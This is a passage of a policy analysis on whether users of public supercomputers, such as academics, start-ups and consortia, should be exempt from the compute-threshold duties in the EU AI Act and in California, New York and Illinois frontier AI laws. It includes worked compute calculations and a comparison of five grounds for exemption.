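The Spanish bid for Lot 2 shows how the roles could overlap. El Derecho lists the consortium's members as the national government, the Catalan government, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing. Multiverse received 800,000 hours on the public supercomputer MareNostrum 5 after the Large AI Grand Challenge. If the bid succeeds, Multiverse will help run a partly public machine and may train its own models there. The Spanish government will belong to the consortium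 that sells time on the machine and could also buy some of that time.

### Department of Energy machines

The US executive order that introduced the cluster rule also told the Department of Energy to expand partnerships with industry and others (Federal Register, 2023). The partnerships were meant to let them use the department's computers to build foundation models for science, energy and national security.

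The department went further in October 2025, when it announced a partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge and another with Nvidia and Oracle for machines at Argonne. Officials said at the time that, under the AMD arrangement, the department would host the computers, the companies would supply the equipment and much of the capital, and both sides would use the computing power. Solstice, the largest of the Argonne machines, was to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each is more than twice as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, so the machine would have a capacity of over 2×10^20 operations per second, twice the limit in the revoked order, and could reach 10^26 operations in about two weeks. How much any one scientist or company could train on it would depend on how the partners divided the time.

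Public land can also hold a wholly private machine. A January 2025 order required federal agencies to lease suitable sites for AI infrastructure, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies. A company that trained a model in a data centre on such a site would use federal land, but its own chips and money.

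The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, could put more of the department's records in one place. *Executive Order No. 14363. Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires a secure, unified platform for the department resources that the mission uses. If the platform kept usage records for each project, the department could see how many hours its own researchers had used across several laboratories. It would see a company's hours on a shared machine only if the partnership agreement required the company to report them.

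## Should academic and small-business users be exempt?

Exempting some users would reduce the work of counting compute on shared public supercomputers, where most projects are small. The EU AI Act already excludes models developed only for scientific research and places fewer duties on open-source developers. New York exempts its universities, and the American state laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But none of the three jurisdictions, the EU, California and New York, exempts a developer simply for training on a public machine.

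### Research in the EU

Under Article 2(6), the AI Act doesn't apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exclusion depends on purpose, so a company laboratory can qualify and a university can fail to. A group easily qualifies if it trains a model to study how networks learn grammar and shares it only with other researchers for that study. If the group publishes the weights for anyone to use, it will have a harder time arguing that research was the only purpose.

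Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A doctoral student who trains fifty models and releases none therefore has no duties as a provider for any of them.

This exclusion fits awkwardly with the duty to notify the Commission during training if a model will pass 10^25 operations. The two could be reconciled if the duty applied only to teams that intend to put their models on the market. A consortium that has promised its funder open weights, as the Frontier AI Grand Challenge requires, would then have to notify the Commission before release, while a team that planned to keep its model in the laboratory would not.

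A recital to the Act is broader. It says that people who develop models for scientific research needn't comply with the rules for general-purpose models, and it omits the word "sole". But a recital only helps interpret the articles, so a university shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Open-source models

The open-source exemptions are more useful to most public projects because they continue after release. A provider that qualifies doesn't have to write technical documentation for the AI Office or provide information to companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The European Commission keeps these two duties because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its data or how the developer respected copyright.

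To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a model must have a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and its provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A research-only licence doesn't meet these conditions, so a university that chose one to keep its model out of commerce would lose the exemptions. The licence would strengthen the university's argument that it wasn't acting commercially, but if that argument failed, it would have to provide the full documentation.

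Start-ups are more likely to have trouble with the ban on monetisation. A model that is free for academics but not for businesses doesn't qualify, and neither does one that people can use only on the provider's own paid or advertising-funded website. Providers seem to be allowed to sell hosted access if they also give the weights away, since the Commission's example covers only exclusive hosting.

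All these exemptions end if the model has systemic risk. A consortium that trains a model using 9×10^24 operations must produce a copyright policy and a data summary. Just above 10^25, it must also document the model fully and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

### Small companies and the 2026 Omnibus

The Act does little for small companies that develop general-purpose models. The same recital says compliance should take account of a provider's size and be simpler for small companies, but the duties don't vary with size.

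The maximum fine for breaching the general-purpose model rules is particularly harsh on small providers. It is the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million, whereas for most other breaches of the Act as adopted in 2024, a small company's maximum is the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore faces a maximum of €15 million instead of €60,000 (3% of its turnover), although the Commission must keep any actual fine proportionate.

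The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, offers some relief. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* (2026), the law extends several measures for small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones, known as small mid-caps. In *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), the trade group ACT welcomes the law for addressing several of its members' concerns, but those concerns were about high-risk AI systems, which have separate rules.

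Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists four main changes: later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. None of these reduces a small model provider's duties. It is unconfirmed whether another provision does, so a start-up training a general-purpose model should assume that its size doesn't exempt it.

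### Revenue tests in the United States

California's SB 53 divides frontier developers by revenue. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework, regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. Smaller ones mainly have to publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

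The revenue test also affects enforcement. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules. A smaller developer that failed to publish its report would be breaking the law but would face no civil penalty under SB 53.

New York now uses the same revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. So does Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* also gives the Illinois compute threshold as 10^26 operations, as does an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states therefore appear to use the same revenue and compute thresholds. Illinois adds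 a yearly independent audit for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Under the earlier Illinois text, a developer that gives an outside group a model mainly for research isn't deploying it, so a company could let a university study an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report. The equivalent provisions in California and New York refer only to developing or evaluating the model. Whether the final Illinois law also exempts universities from its duties is unconfirmed.

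A proposed federal act, GAAIA, would also use the $500 million figure. UIDP, an organisation focused on university-industry partnerships, expects the act could affect universities indirectly, for example through procurement and research agreements.

Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it is a poor measure of how large a model a developer can train. By this measure, a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing counts as small, as does a start-up with a large grant of free machine time, because neither investment nor the grant is revenue.

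### New York's university exemption

New York's RAISE Act still exempted universities after negotiations over the final text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Summaries of the final law from Morrison Foerster and MultiState (*New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*) both list the exemption.

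The amendment in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is narrower than those summaries suggest. It exempts accredited colleges and universities "in New York State", and only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. A university in Massachusetts would not be exempt, even though the Act could apply to its model if people used the model in New York.

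The Act also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share a supercomputer. This exemption comes closest to covering a public machine, but it applies to the consortium and its institute, not to everyone who uses the computer. A start-up with time on the machine would have to rely on the ordinary revenue test.

So far, the university exemption matters little for shared machines. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which is roughly 15 times the largest company grant on MareNostrum 5.

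### CalCompute

SB 53 has no university exemption, as both Morrison Foerster and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) point out. It also treats users of CalCompute, the public computing cluster it plans for, the same as anyone else. A company that trained a frontier model there would have the same duties as if it had rented the chips commercially.

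CalCompute is still only a plan. SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium to design it, preferably as part of the University of California, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. This work depends on state funding, and it is unconfirmed whether the state has provided any. In its report, the consortium must recommend how CalCompute should choose its users and projects. It could recommend asking applicants which models they will start from and how much compute they expect to use, which would be more useful to a regulator than an exemption.

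SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A company sharing one of the Department of Energy's supercomputers could use this exception only if its contract required something that SB 53 forbade, or forbade something that SB 53 required.

### Five possible grounds for exemption

A legislator who wanted to go further could exempt users because of their institution, their purpose, their size, the size of their allocation, or their use of a public machine. Three cases show how differently these grounds would work:

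- a doctoral project with 5,000 GPU-hours;
- a start-up with 2.4 million GPU-hours, which it uses to train one closed language model;
- a public consortium whose model reaches 1.04×10^25 operations, as in the earlier worked example.

The doctoral project doesn't need an exemption to stay below the lower European threshold. On H100s at 40% utilisation, it can perform 7.1×10^21 operations, and even at the chips' peak 16-bit speed it would perform less than a fifth of the threshold. The Commission originally proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations, which the project would have reached at 56% utilisation.

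The start-up can perform about 3.4×10^24 operations on the same chips, so its model would be well above 10^23 and the start-up would have the ordinary duties of a provider. The consortium would have the systemic-risk duties as well. None of the three is close to the American threshold.

| Ground | Doctoral project | Start-up | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Exempt | Not exempt | Universities exempt, companies not |
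| Purpose | Exempt | Exempt until release | Exempt until release |
| Developer's size | Depends whether the student or the university counts | Exempt | Depends whose revenue counts |
| Size of allocation | Exempt | Exempt only under a high limit | Each grant could be exempt |
| Public machine | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The criteria for reviewing SB 53's definitions could also serve as practical tests for these grounds. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition covers them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify whether it applies.

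An exemption for institutions does well on all three tests when one university trains a model alone, but it is much harder to apply to a consortium. If a university holds the grant, a company supplies the engineers, and both publish the model, exempting only the university might leave the company with duties but without the records it needs to meet them.

An exemption based on purpose is closer to what legislators care about, but a model's purpose can change after training. A start-up can truthfully call its work research until it launches a product. The EU deals with this by ending the exclusion when the model is released, which makes it more a postponement than an exemption. A team still has to keep records during training in case it later decides to release the model.

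An exemption based on the developer's revenue can miss the smallest users. A doctoral student has no revenue, but the student's university might have more than $500 million. The exemption can also cover large consortia. Twenty organisations with revenue of $400 million each have $8 billion in total, but each is below the limit. SB 53 adds the revenue of affiliates, but most consortium partners aren't affiliates because they neither control one another nor have a common owner. New York's RAISE Act counts a group of persons acting in concert as one person, so the state could treat the partners as a single developer. It is unclear whether the state would then add up their revenue.

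Hosting centres can easily check the size of an allocation, but only on their own machines. If a legislator exempted every grant up to 2 million GPU-hours, the start-up's grant of 2.4 million wouldn't qualify. The consortium's two grants, of 1.5 million and 2 million, both would, even though its finished model used three times as many operations as the start-up's. The Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance had a similar flaw because it was based on the size of each purchase, regardless of what the buyer trained. A limit on allocations works only if someone adds up the grants and includes the compute used to train the starting model.

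Exempting projects because they use a public machine would be the hardest exemption to justify, although it would be the easiest to verify. All three projects would be exempt, while a fourth team that trained the same model as the consortium on rented chips would be subject to every duty. The exemption would also give companies a reason to move their largest training runs to public centres.

### Costs for small developers

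The best argument for exemptions is that legislators never meant compute thresholds to burden small developers. SB 53's opening findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) list as an advantage of compute that it rises with cost, so regulators can concentrate on the developers with the most money. Free time on a public supercomputer breaks this connection, because a developer can use a lot of compute without having much money.

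The doctoral project shows why this argument is weak. Most small users stay below the thresholds, so an exemption would help only the few whose models cross them, and the thresholds exist to identify those models.

Heim and Koessler expect cheaper computing and better algorithms to bring developers with fewer resources above any fixed threshold. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But Heim and Koessler treat the growing burden as a reason to consider raising the threshold, which would help every developer in the same position. The Commission raised its lower threshold from 10^22 to 10^23, partly because of academic models, without having to define who counts as an academic.

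Supporters of exemptions can also point to fixed costs. Writing a copyright policy takes a five-person company about as long as it takes a large one, and the small company has fewer people to do it. ACT similarly called the rules for high-risk systems disproportionate for small companies. Its complaint is only weak evidence about general-purpose models, because it comes from a trade group and concerns different duties. A start-up that released its model as open source would need only the copyright policy and the data summary, so an exemption would save it little.

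The consortium's much stronger complaint is that testing a model for systemic risks and protecting its weights require specialists a university may not employ. But an exemption would remove the tests as well as the expense. EuroHPC could instead pay for the tests by adding machine time and staff for safety evaluations to any award likely to produce a model above 10^25 operations. Setting aside 5% of the consortium's second grant would provide 100,000 GPU-hours. The Commission doesn't count compute used for evaluations towards the threshold.

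Public centres vet projects for eligibility and technical quality, but they do so before the model exists. A reviewer who finds that a team can use 2 million GPU-hours efficiently has learned little about what its model will be able to do. This vetting is therefore a weak basis for arguing, as a supporter of an exemption might, that a second set of checks is unnecessary.

### Risks from exempt models

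The main objection to exemptions is that a model's risks don't depend on who paid for the computer. Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute tends to produce more capable models, which people can misuse in more serious ways and rely on more heavily. This reasoning also applies to free compute. California's legislators made a related point in the findings of SB 53, where they warned that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

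Critics of compute thresholds could answer that the number of operations is a weak indicator of risk. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made this objection in 2024 and warned that fixed thresholds might soon be obsolete. If she is right, applying the full set of duties to a public model because it reached 1.04×10^25 operations may be a waste of effort. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took nearly 50 times as many operations, and newer private models are stronger than Grok 4.

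Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy. They would use tests of the model to help decide what its developer must do. This approach suits the consortium better than an exemption for universities because it is based on what the model can do.

The AI Act already has a procedure of this kind. When the consortium notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission says it will consider benchmark results and how far the model exceeds the threshold. It also expects the level of the "most advanced" models to rise over time. A consortium should therefore have a reasonable case if its model is barely above 10^25 operations and performs well below current private models. If the Commission agrees, the systemic-risk duties end when it informs the consortium, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

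The objection that compute is a poor proxy also weighs against exempting small allocations. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of the pre-training compute. For a model the size of Apertus 70B, 1% is about 47,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would fit within a Fast Lane grant. Few projects will achieve gains that large, especially if the original developer has already made the obvious improvements, but the possibility makes it unwise to assume that a small grant can't greatly improve a model.

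Research models can also become products quickly. Under the Commission's rules, an open-source licence must permit commercial use, so any company can put a university's open model into a product on the day of its release, even if the university had no commercial aim. An exemption based on the university's aim would not account for how people use the model after release.

An exemption for institutions could also cover a company's work. Suppose a company pays a New York university to train a model with 1.2×10^26 operations, sends engineers to help and then takes the weights. Both could then claim to have no duties. The university might call its part academic research, and the company could argue that it didn't train the model. If the company later fine-tuned the weights with 10^24 operations, it could also argue that its own use of compute was far below the threshold.

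New York would have two good arguments that the Act still applies when a university trains a frontier model for a company. The Act covers anyone who "initiated" the training, which could include the company that commissioned it. It also exempts universities only "to the extent" that they are doing academic research, and training a model for a paying company may not qualify. A legislator could close the gap more firmly by ending the exemption as soon as a commercial partner receives the weights.

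### Removing duties or removing operations

An exemption can remove a developer's duties but still count its computing operations toward the model's total, or it can exclude those operations as well. New York's university exemption and the EU's open-source exemptions affect only duties, while the Commission's rule on publicly accessible synthetic data changes which operations are counted.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because researchers have established the link between compute and performance for that stage, and because many downstream developers repeatedly fine-tune the same model. This would spare small teams a lot of record-keeping. It would also leave out reinforcement learning for reasoning, which can use far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning.

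Whether the law counts a university's operations matters most when a small company builds on academic work. Suppose a university trains an open model with 6.7×10^24 operations, and a start-up uses its entire compute grant of 3.4×10^24 operations to continue training it. Under the Commission's apparent approach to inherited weights, the total is just over 10^25 operations, and the start-up has to notify. If the law excluded the university's operations, the start-up would report only its own 3.4×10^24, although the finished model would be the same.

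Exempting the university from recording its compute could hurt small companies too. If the university published too little for anyone to estimate the total, the Commission's low fallback limit for modifications would apply. A start-up modifying the university's model could then become a provider after using less than half of a full Fast Lane grant.
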